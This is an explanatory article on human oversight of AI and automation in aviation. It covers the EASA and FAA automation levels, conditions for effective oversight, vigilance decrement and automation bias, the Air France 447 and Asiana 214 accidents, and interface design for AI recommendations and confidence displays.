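# Human oversight of AI in aviation: interface design, alert timing and override

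## Who oversees aviation AI, and what oversight requires

Human oversight in aviation is a person's practical ability to notice, understand and correct what an automated system does in time to prevent harm. Aircraft have used automation for decades, from autopilots to the computers that manage a route. Nearly all of it is conventional, meaning that engineers wrote its rules. An AI-based system has at least one part built with machine learning, in which engineers train a model on examples, or with another AI technique. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), notes that written requirements may not fully describe how a trained model behaves, and that its performance depends heavily on data. The person supervising it therefore has less information about how it will behave than someone supervising an autopilot. But most of what researchers and accident investigators know about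 oversight comes from conventional automation, so it matters which kind of system a finding concerns.

Three kinds of people oversee aviation AI, all of whom EASA calls "end users". A pilot on board can look out of the window and take the controls. An air traffic controller sees aircraft as tracks on a display and acts by instructing pilots. A remote pilot at a ground station relies on a data link to monitor and control the aircraft, and is sometimes responsible for several drones.

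The clearest examples of AI for each of them are still trials, plans or illustrations. For the pilot on board, Daedalean has built a visual landing guidance system that uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images. Daedalean has tested it in the cockpit of an Eclipse jet, and EASA used the design as a worked example in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois thought the agency might approve other products first, starting with systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection.

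The example for air traffic controllers is a planned use of AI. In *Duffy*, Ryan (2026) reports that US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in September that AI could help identify routes around or through weather, with controllers still making the decisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had awarded a contract in June for AI software at its Command Center, and Duffy described the wider adoption as "a slow roll into the airspace". For remote pilots, the only example is an illustration in EASA's concept paper, in which an operator supervising a fleet of drones ends one drone's flight in response to an alert.

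A person overseeing aviation AI needs situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Modes, the states that determine how an automated system behaves and responds to commands, can make this harder. For example, the same knob may set an angle of descent in one mode and a rate of descent in another. An alert is a signal, such as a light, sound, message or vibration, that directs a person's attention to a condition that needs it. An override is a human action that stops, reverses or replaces what the system is doing. To prevent harm, the person must complete every step of an intervention sequence: notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, act, and return the aircraft to a safe state.

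### Two scales for dividing the work

The person's share of the sequence depends on how much the system does, which European and American regulators grade differently. EASA grades by authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Its 2024 concept paper set out Levels 1A to 3B, and EASA now lists a Level 0 below them.

| EASA level | What the AI-based system does | Authority of the end user |
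| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct end-user interaction and no link to a decision | Not graded |
| 1A | Helps the end user gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the end user choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the end user's direction | Full; the end user can check every decision and intervene in every action |
| 2B | Takes some decisions in relative independence, and shares out tasks with the end user in real time | Partial; the end user can still intervene in every action |
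| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no end user involved | None |

An applicant classifies the whole AI-based system once, at the highest level it can reach, and chooses the higher level if in doubt. The classification stays the same even if the system operates at a lower level for most of a flight. Oversight changes most between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2B, the end user can intervene at any time, but at Level 3A they can do so only when safety or security requires it. The 2024 guidance stopped at Level 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue that also explores Level 3, including operations where the end user is remote or absent.

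The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025) grades automation task by task and treats AI as one form of automation among others. The FAA considers broad terms like "autonomous aircraft" unhelpful for setting requirements, because an aircraft may fully automate one task and barely automate another. The framework's four categories depend on what the automation can do, whether the pilot must monitor it, and whether the pilot could do the task instead.

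| FAA category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all possible conditions | No | No |

In a hypothetical example, a flight's destination has closed, and the crew must choose another airport based on fuel, weather and runway length. An AI system ranks three candidates, and the pilot chooses one and flies there. On EASA's scale, this is Level 1B because the pilot has full authority, makes the decision and carries it out. On the FAA's scale, choosing the airport is an assistive task, meaning the pilot performs it with help.

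The two scales agree up to this point, but they treat subtasks differently. EASA tells applicants not to divide a system into lower-level functions when they classify it, because doing so can make the level too high. The FAA says that it may be necessary to break high-level tasks down. If the system also calculates by itself whether the aircraft can stop on each runway, and the pilot has to check the result, the FAA's category for that calculation is supervised. The pilot must then be able to recognise a wrong figure and produce a correct one by other means. The label "1B" alone does not show this requirement. EASA also allows a Level 1B system to present only a subset of the options, so a pilot with "full authority" may never consider an airport that the system leaves out.

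A small design change moves the system up both scales. If the system loads the route and turns the aircraft after the pilot accepts a proposal, the FAA category for flying the diversion becomes supervised. EASA places automatic execution of a pilot's decision at Level 2A. A note in the same passage allows some automatic execution at Level 1, but the rule for doubtful cases points to 2A. At either level, the pilot now has to watch the manoeuvre as well as judge the proposal, and needs a way to stop it.

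If the system chose the airport and flew there without supervision, with a pilot still able to take over, the closest labels would be the FAA's "alternative" and EASA's 3A. The two are not quite equivalent, because the FAA requires no supervision while alternative automation is running, whereas 3A relies on a person who is ready to respond when an alert comes.

### Teammate or tool

EASA's 2024 paper called Level 2 "human-AI teaming", while the FAA's framework lists "teaming" among the words to avoid. EASA uses the term because manufacturers told the agency that they planned to move from assisting functions to systems that decide and act alongside a person, and designers of these systems need guidance on matters that simple tools don't raise. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that EASA's own roadmap projects such teaming this decade. EASA divides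 Level 2 into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the system helps the end user reach their own goal, and the designer fixes the division of tasks in advance. In collaboration, the system and the user share a goal and must communicate because they change the division of tasks as they work. EASA's example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot that uses natural language in an aircraft with a reduced crew.

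The FAA says "Automation is a tool, not a person," because personification can give people a wrong mental model of what a system can do. A pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to speak up when it is confused, but a learned model can produce a wrong answer with no sign of trouble. Avinash Pinto of the MITRE Corporation told FAA and industry meetings in July 2024 that pilots need to understand AI as a distinct system with its own modes and malfunctions, according to Halldale's *Sorry Siri, Apologies Alexa, You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot*. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap also ties its advice against human-centred language to the clear assignment of responsibility, which for a system's performance rests with its designer and developer.

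The claim that the word "teaming" misleads pilots is plausible, but the FAA cites no experiment in the framework to support it. The FAA calls its lowest category "assistive", even though it advises against "assistant". EASA partly concedes the FAA's point about wording. In its paper, it says that AI-based systems have a "situation representation" rather than situation awareness, and that it uses the term "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading. By September 2026 the agency was calling Level 2 "cooperation or collaboration", and mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the proposed third issue, applies "teaming" only to Level 2B.

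The remaining dispute is partly substantive. The FAA has no category for a task that passes back and forth between pilot and machine during flight under partial authority, so it would have to grade each task in each condition. EASA is right that somebody must design those exchanges, but a designer can do so without telling the pilot that the machine is a teammate, and the FAA's caution has few drawbacks.

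### What makes oversight effective

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the central text in European law. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) summarises the requirements: the overseer must have access to the system's capabilities and limitations, be able to detect and address problems, avoid over-reliance, and be able to stop or modify the operation if needed. The oversight measures should fit the risk and the context. The article applies to aviation indirectly, through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation regulation, and the EASA specifications that respond to it are still in draft.

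*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Its examples come mostly from factories, hiring and self-driving vehicles, but all four conditions also apply to aviation.

The first is causal power, meaning the overseer can make a difference to the outcome. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A remote pilot's command for a drone to return is also a pseudo-option if the data link has already dropped. An option available for only a split second may be no more useful.

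Epistemic access means sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the state of the system, the possible interventions and their effects. A controller who receives a suggested route around a storm lacks this access if the display doesn't show that the weather data are twenty minutes old. Someone overseeing a machine-learning system also needs to know whether it is still inside its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions within which its developers have shown that it performs as intended. A pilot following camera-based landing guidance into haze that the training images didn't cover may have no way to tell whether the system is still inside its ODD.

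An overseer also needs self-control, here meaning the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. Sterz and colleagues describe a job monitoring autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. A pilot several hours into a quiet night cruise is in much the same position, and in such cases the fault lies with the job rather than the person.

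The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer must want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their proper weight. A captain who rejects a sound diversion to save the airline the cost of two hundred hotel rooms fails this condition. An employer can also cause this failure. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand.

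The four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each a given job requires. They sort sixteen factors by the conditions they usually affect. The five system design factors, such as intervention options and understandable outputs, affect only causal power and epistemic access. Training, fatigue, motivation and job design affect the other two conditions. This sorting is the researchers' judgement, not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, a perfect display and override button would still leave two of the four conditions for the airline, control centre or drone operator to meet.

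In the same account, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if the first three conditions hold. EASA writes that at Level 2 the end user "consistently remains accountable for the operations". Accountability in a regulation differs from moral responsibility, so an end user who had no usable override, or no idea that anything was wrong, could be accountable without being morally responsible. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call the result an illusion of human control, in which people hold the responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. In a drone-oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than participants who had one. This finding does not show how well they oversaw the drone.

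EASA, as a regulator, takes a similar view. In a paper for the September 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific directors general of civil aviation in Kuala Lumpur, it asked for a workable human role that includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and said that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". EASA offered no evidence for this claim, which needs some because everything up to Level 2B on the agency's own scale relies on a person who can step in.

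## Why a human's presence is not enough

Human intervention can fail quite often even when the person is good at every step. Suppose a pilot notices 90% of failures, understands 90% of those, and acts in time on 95% of the ones understood. The pilot then corrects 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%, of failures, and about 23% go uncorrected. Even if the pilot noticed every failure, 14.5% would go uncorrected. If the override did not work, the pilot could not correct any of them.

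The multiplication is valid only if each figure is the chance of completing a step after completing the earlier ones. Testing each step separately may not measure this. An instructor who announces a failure and then times the response learns how well the pilot acts with all the available time. In service, the pilot has only the time left after noticing and understanding the failure. If slow noticing cuts the chance of acting in time from 0.95 to 0.6, about 51% of failures are not acted on in time, even though the pilot notices and understands as many as before.

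Failures at these steps also share causes. Fatigue makes it harder to notice a problem and to understand it, and a storm that ices up a sensor also gives the crew more to do. An average success rate from ordinary flights is therefore a poor guide to the flights on which the system fails.

### Watching for rare failures

In the Second World War, British radar observers flying over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more signs of German submarines as a watch went on, even though they had extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, volunteers watched a pointer step around a dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the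 US National Research Council. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have found it in many later experiments.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The historical review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) describes this work and a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun on how often targets appear. Their volunteers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, people detected a smaller proportion of them and raised fewer false alarms.

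After 75 years, researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. Observers may become worse at telling a target from the background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop attending to the display. The cause matters to a designer because a sound might regain the attention of a pilot who has stopped looking but help less with one who saw a deviation and dismissed it.

These were simple laboratory tasks, and an airliner has alarms for many of the failures its designers foresaw. So the findings apply most directly to failures that trigger no alarm, such as a learned model giving a wrong but plausible answer.

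Rare failures also complicate the safety case for a more reliable system. Suppose a system fails on 100 of every 100,000 flights and the pilot misses 23% of the failures, so 23 go uncaught. Engineers then cut the failures to 10, but the pilot, who now almost never sees one, misses 60% of them, so six go uncaught. The improved system is much safer, but a manufacturer who assumed that the pilot still caught 77% would predict about two uncaught failures instead of six.

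### Relying on automation that usually works

Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has so far been reliable. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Forty people flew four 30-minute sessions on a computer simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions it missed.

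When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Complacency in this experiment therefore looks more like a busy person's decision about where to direct attention than like laziness. The result seems to conflict with Mackworth's, since the Clock Test volunteers also had only one task and still got worse. But Mackworth's sessions were four times as long, and the double steps may have been harder to see than the malfunctions, so the later result is weak evidence that a dedicated monitor would stay alert through a night flight.

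Automation bias is relying on a system's output instead of checking other evidence. It can lead people to follow wrong instructions or to miss events the system fails to report. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors with 80 students on a simple flight task. Half had an aid that prompted them to respond to gauges and map points, and half used the instruments alone. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid was fallible and the instruments were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for the others. For another six, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the aided students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

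Excessive trust does not explain this well, because the students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. They thought it reported about 81% of events, when it actually reported 94%.

The aided group still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. Compared with the unaided group, it gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 routine events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. The aid is therefore a net benefit if all errors are equally serious, but it does more harm than good if an error when the aid fails is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a routine error, which is easy to imagine in an aircraft.

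Pilots make the same kinds of error as students with ten minutes of practice. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. However, when the researchers tried to create accountability experimentally, it made no significant difference, so an airline cannot assume that a rule making pilots accountable would have the same effect.

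Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, even though researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Their decision was somewhat defensible, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine and a real fire leaves little time for investigation. But it shows that pilots who know about other evidence may still not use it.

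Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Automation bias also occurs in teams, so a second pilot is not a fully independent check.

Most of this work used conventional automation or simulated aids. In *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) argues that the problem carries over to AI because people anchor on a recommendation and then look for information to judge it. A pilot who sees an AI system's first choice of diversion airport no longer makes an independent choice. The system's opacity makes this worse, because its users and developers may not know where its training has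 left it biased.

### Losing the skills to step in

A pilot who notices a failure still needs the skills to deal with it. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. They could still scan instruments and handle the controls mostly well, even though only two of them sometimes practised without the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.

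The pilots' cognitive skills were weaker. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but they failed to keep track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

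The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for three instrument faults, then introduced the faults. The results come close to measuring each step of the intervention sequence.

| Fault | Said that something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
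| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| Blocked airspeed system | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

The last row shows that pilots can succeed at each step but still be too late. Every pilot noticed the airspeed fault and all but one diagnosed it, but by then all but one had followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half of them set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures in training did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones.

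Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more during the session set off more stall warnings, with a correlation of 0.76. This fits the idea that cognitive skills fade when pilots stop following what the automation does, but the study cannot establish it because the researchers tested each pilot once and had no comparison group with less exposure to automation. The experiment was also harder than a normal flight, because the copilot worked for the researchers and did not point out problems.

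A more recent review, *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025), identified 73 cases in which airliner crews lost control in flight between 2010 and 2024. In 41 of them, safety reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or improper control inputs. Because the count combines these factors, it does not show how many cases came from lost handling skills. Leonidov's model of skill loss is less reliable because it uses a 30% decline over four months that he attributes to Casner and colleagues, whose paper contains no such measurement.

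In a survey published by EASA (2025), aviation professionals worried that human knowledge and abilities would degrade if AI took over even part of their tasks. Their worry is reasonable given the 747 results, since AI systems are likely to take over more of the cognitive work.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew largely on industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they cannot work out how to automate. People must monitor the automation, which they do badly over long periods, and take over when it fails, which requires more skill than routine operation. Yet the automation has removed the routine practice that maintains this skill. And if the designers chose a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person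 cannot easily check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

The experiments above support most of the argument's premises, though the evidence for skill loss is less direct than the evidence on monitoring. The argument also assumes that a person has to be the fallback. If a system can reliably reach a safe state on its own, much of the irony disappears, but its designers then have to prove that it can.

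Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested part of the argument in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance clearly improved and workload tended to fall, but people had poorer situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to helping select an action.

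That boundary lies roughly between Levels 1A and 1B on EASA's scale. The experiments predate today's learned systems, but this placement suggests that recovery may start to worsen while the pilot has full authority, well before the Level 3 systems that regulators treat most cautiously.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The plane's automation was conventional. The final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, describes second by second what happened after control passed from the autopilot to the crew.

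The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, and the captain had left the cockpit about ten minutes earlier. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice had disrupted the pitot probes, which supply the pressure readings used to calculate airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls also switched to a mode with fewer protections. The copilot who was flying said "I have the controls" and raised the nose, and a stall warning sounded briefly twice.

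An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Within 11 seconds of the disconnection, the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds". He then pointed out that they were climbing and asked several times to descend. The copilot who was flying lowered the nose somewhat. The left-hand speed became valid again after 29 seconds of false readings. By 2:10:49, the nose was only about 6 degrees up and the wings were meeting the air at slightly less than 5 degrees.

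Two seconds later, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot who was flying applied full thrust and raised the nose again. The warning lasted 54 seconds, during which the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. The captain returned near the end of the warning. Moments later, all the recorded speeds became invalid and the warning stopped. The aircraft was now falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, with its wings meeting the air at more than 40 degrees.

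The warning had stopped while the stall was getting worse, because the system no longer had valid measurements. About half a minute later, the copilot lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A crew that did not know why the warning had stopped could easily conclude that lowering the nose was a mistake, although it was the correct action. The recording ended at 2:14:28, 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The most useful part of that time was the first 100 seconds or so, before the aircraft was in a deep stall and the warning stopped.

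The crew of Air France 447 quickly noticed that something was wrong, and the controls still worked, but they didn't understand what was happening. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never referred to the stall warning or to the shaking that accompanies a stall. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) gives a partial reason, that the flight director was directing the pilot to raise the nose. The investigators could explain most of the nose-up inputs but not all. In the 747 experiment, three-quarters of the pilots made the opposite choice, ignoring a correct flight director to follow a faulty altimeter. In both cases, the difficulty was deciding which instrument to believe.

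Training alone had not solved the problem. All three pilots had completed a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during roughly the previous two training seasons, and the copilot who was flying had done it four months earlier. The crew were also the last defence against a known probe fault. According to AVweb, Airbus and Air France had recognised the probes' deficiencies, and Air France had begun replacing them two days before the crash. EASA had considered the icing incidents and decided not to make the replacement mandatory.

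The autopilot at least disconnected when its data became unreliable. A learned system might keep running with a wrong output, and its users would have to notice the failure as well as diagnose it. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) adds that no amount of theoretical training would let pilots follow such a system's calculations without further explanation from the system.

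### Why crews and automation are both worth having

Accident reports are one-sided because they describe the failures that crews did not catch. The FAA credits pilots with managing failures and conditions that designers did not anticipate. In November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore and damaged several other systems. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through the resulting checklists and landed safely almost two hours after take-off. All 469 people on board survived. The outcome differed from that of Air France 447 partly because the A380 remained controllable and its crew had time.

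The FAA also says that automation has reduced the risks of losing control, colliding in mid-air and flying into terrain. Its framework gives no figures for this, but Skitka's experiment shows that such a gain is compatible with automation bias, because an aid can prevent many ordinary errors while making its own failures harder to catch. The limits of relying on a human's presence therefore don't justify removing the automation, and removing the human would remove the ability to handle surprises.

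### Designing for the whole sequence

Designers should first consider how much time a person would have to respond. If a failure becomes unrecoverable before a person could plausibly notice and understand it, better training will not make that person an effective safeguard. HFES recommends that systems capable of causing harm revert to a safe state when they fail. Where people do have time, the handover has to show them clearly what has failed and what still works. Air France 447's crew had to work this out from conflicting displays.

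The person's job also needs designing. The evidence suggests that people do worst at watching a reliable system for hours, so it is worth building breaks, feedback and active checking into the work. For example, a pilot can estimate when to begin a descent before looking at the computer's answer. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring, but question whether much improvement is possible when a system seldom fails. Exposure to failures may also help. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first trained with frequent signals later detected more, even when signals had become rare. Instructors can safely provide this exposure in simulators, if they vary the failures and do not announce them.

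Finally, a manufacturer has to test whether people can detect an AI system's failures and take control in the time available. HFES calls for realistic tests of this with representative users, allowing for low vigilance and competing tasks. Testing an alert pilot who knows that a failure is coming would not show how pilots respond when they are inattentive or busy. A better test would introduce the failure without notice, late in a long and uneventful session, while the pilot is busy with something else.

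## What the interface must show

To step in usefully, an overseer needs to know what the automated system is doing, what it will do next, what information it relies on, how likely its output is to be right, and whether it is still within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for. Pilots have needed the first three from autopilots and flight management computers for decades. The last two matter more with machine learning because a learned system's failures are harder to predict.

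### A mode that the crew misread

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather, killing three of the 307 people on board. The aircraft's automation was conventional. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had switched off automatic speed control without realising it.

The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying, an experienced captain who was new to the 777, wanted to descend faster. He selected "flight level change", a mode in which the autopilot flies towards the altitude the crew has set. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. That was above the aircraft, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts thrust to maintain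 speed, into a mode called HOLD, where it stays on but does not move the levers.

None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The speed fell below the target of 137 knots, to about 103 just before impact. The crew recognised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

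The word HOLD appeared at the top of each pilot's main screen, with a box around it for the first ten seconds. But a pilot who read it still had to remember that this mode meant nothing was controlling the speed. The pilot flying also wrongly expected the autothrottle to add thrust if the aircraft got too slow, which it does in some other modes but not in HOLD. The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent and failing to monitor the speed. It said the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately, contributed to the accident.

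A label such as "speed not controlled" would have shown the crew the consequence instead of a code word. It might not have saved them, because they also missed the falling speed on the same screen. But a pilot who believes the automation is holding the speed has less reason to check it, so a clearer label could have prompted them to look.

The problem may be harder with a learned system, because its behaviour can shift gradually as its inputs change, without switching from one named mode to another. Designers can then display what the system is currently controlling and where the aircraft will be in the next minute or so, since neither depends on a mode name.

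### What a recommendation leaves out

Someone who receives advice needs to know what information it is based on and what was left out. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a planning tool and four cases, each a flight with bad weather ahead. Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map while the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The remaining ten had both tools and saw a recommended route as soon as each case opened. The software used optimisation, not machine learning.

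For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the software treated the weather forecast as certain and so recommended a route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose this one, compared with three of the ten who could request a route and four of the ten who received one automatically. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes this as the automatic design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan as the sketching design. But the difference is only three pilots. If the two designs were equally risky, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 15% of the time.

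Nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic recommendation worked out more than one kind of route in detail, so they were not accepting it blindly. Several rejected a western route solely because moderate turbulence was forecast near the end. They then chose the recommended route without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Telling these pilots to consider alternatives would have achieved little, since they already had.

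Leaving pilots to plan without help also caused problems. In another case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm, into headwinds that three of them had not looked up. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. At most one of the other 20 pilots made this mistake. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reports on 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers and concludes that an early recommendation affects both how people assess the situation and which solution they choose.

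This suggests helping people before they have to decide. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested the idea on 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tool for choosing a diversion airport. The simplest was a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distances. The second recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third offered "continuous support", which highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight but never recommended an airport. The fourth gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. A hand-tuned formula produced the advice, but it weighed too many criteria for pilots to trace a result easily.

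In the last of three scenarios, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool ranked Hanover, the usual alternative, first. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it, and the tool's ranking formula did not include traffic. The researchers counted pilots as relying too much on the tool if they chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

| Version of the tool | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
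| --- | --- |
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

This error was significantly more common with recommendations than with the table alone (p = 0.02, one-sided). The experiment does not show that continuous support is safer than recommendations, because chance could easily explain a difference between six pilots and four. Continuous support also introduced a bias by marking slightly wet runways at Berlin and other airports in red. Pilots found the colour hard to ignore even when they judged the runways to be fine, while those with the plain table dismissed the same runway data in a few words.

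The benefits for speed were clearer. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three kinds of support decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner, on average, than those with the table. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both kinds decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots with recommendations alone, although this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). An airliner covers about ten nautical miles in 82 seconds. Many of the faster pilots had already chosen Casablanca for an urgent emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while the others had to check it from scratch.

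The pilots' questions about the tool were mostly about what its figures covered. Seventeen of the 32 asked questions of this kind, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve or whether the stopping margin allowed for a technical failure. Only three asked why the tool had recommended a particular airport. Explaining the formula would therefore not have answered most of their questions.

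A general disclaimer about what the AI leaves out does not seem to be enough. Zhang and colleagues told every pilot that the AI considered only what was in the table, but six of the eight pilots who received recommendations still overlooked traffic. A display could name the missing factor beside the recommendation ("traffic at Hanover not included"), but the experiment did not test this, and designers can name only the omissions they know about.

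### How confident the system is

If pilots know only that a system is right 95% of the time, they cannot tell which outputs to check. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA therefore expects an AI-based system to be able to indicate its confidence in each output, based on measurements or a calculation of its uncertainty (objective EXP-04). The system should also monitor whether that confidence stays within the level specified for the operation (EXP-07).

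Some evidence from aviation suggests that showing pilots an aid's confidence helps. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with a neural-network-based aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and was more willing to reverse a first response that was not working.

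These benefits depend on calibration, meaning that outputs with a stated confidence of 95% are right about 95% of the time. Suppose a landing guidance system displays 95% on each of 1,000 approaches. If the figure is calibrated, the system locates the runway correctly on about 950 approaches and makes about 50 errors. If it is correct on only 800, the pilots face 200 errors, four times as many as the displayed figure implies. As Zhang and colleagues note, good calibration is often difficult to achieve, and a model can be wrong with high confidence.

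A confidence figure can be calibrated on average and still mislead. Suppose a system displays 95% confidence on each of 1,000 approaches. In clear air it is correct on 891 of 900 approaches, and in haze it is correct on 59 of 100. The total is 950, which matches the displayed 95%, yet a pilot in haze is relying on guidance that is wrong 41% of the time. A useful display would show about 99% in clear air and 59% in haze. Manufacturers therefore need to check calibration separately for the conditions in which pilots most need the figure.

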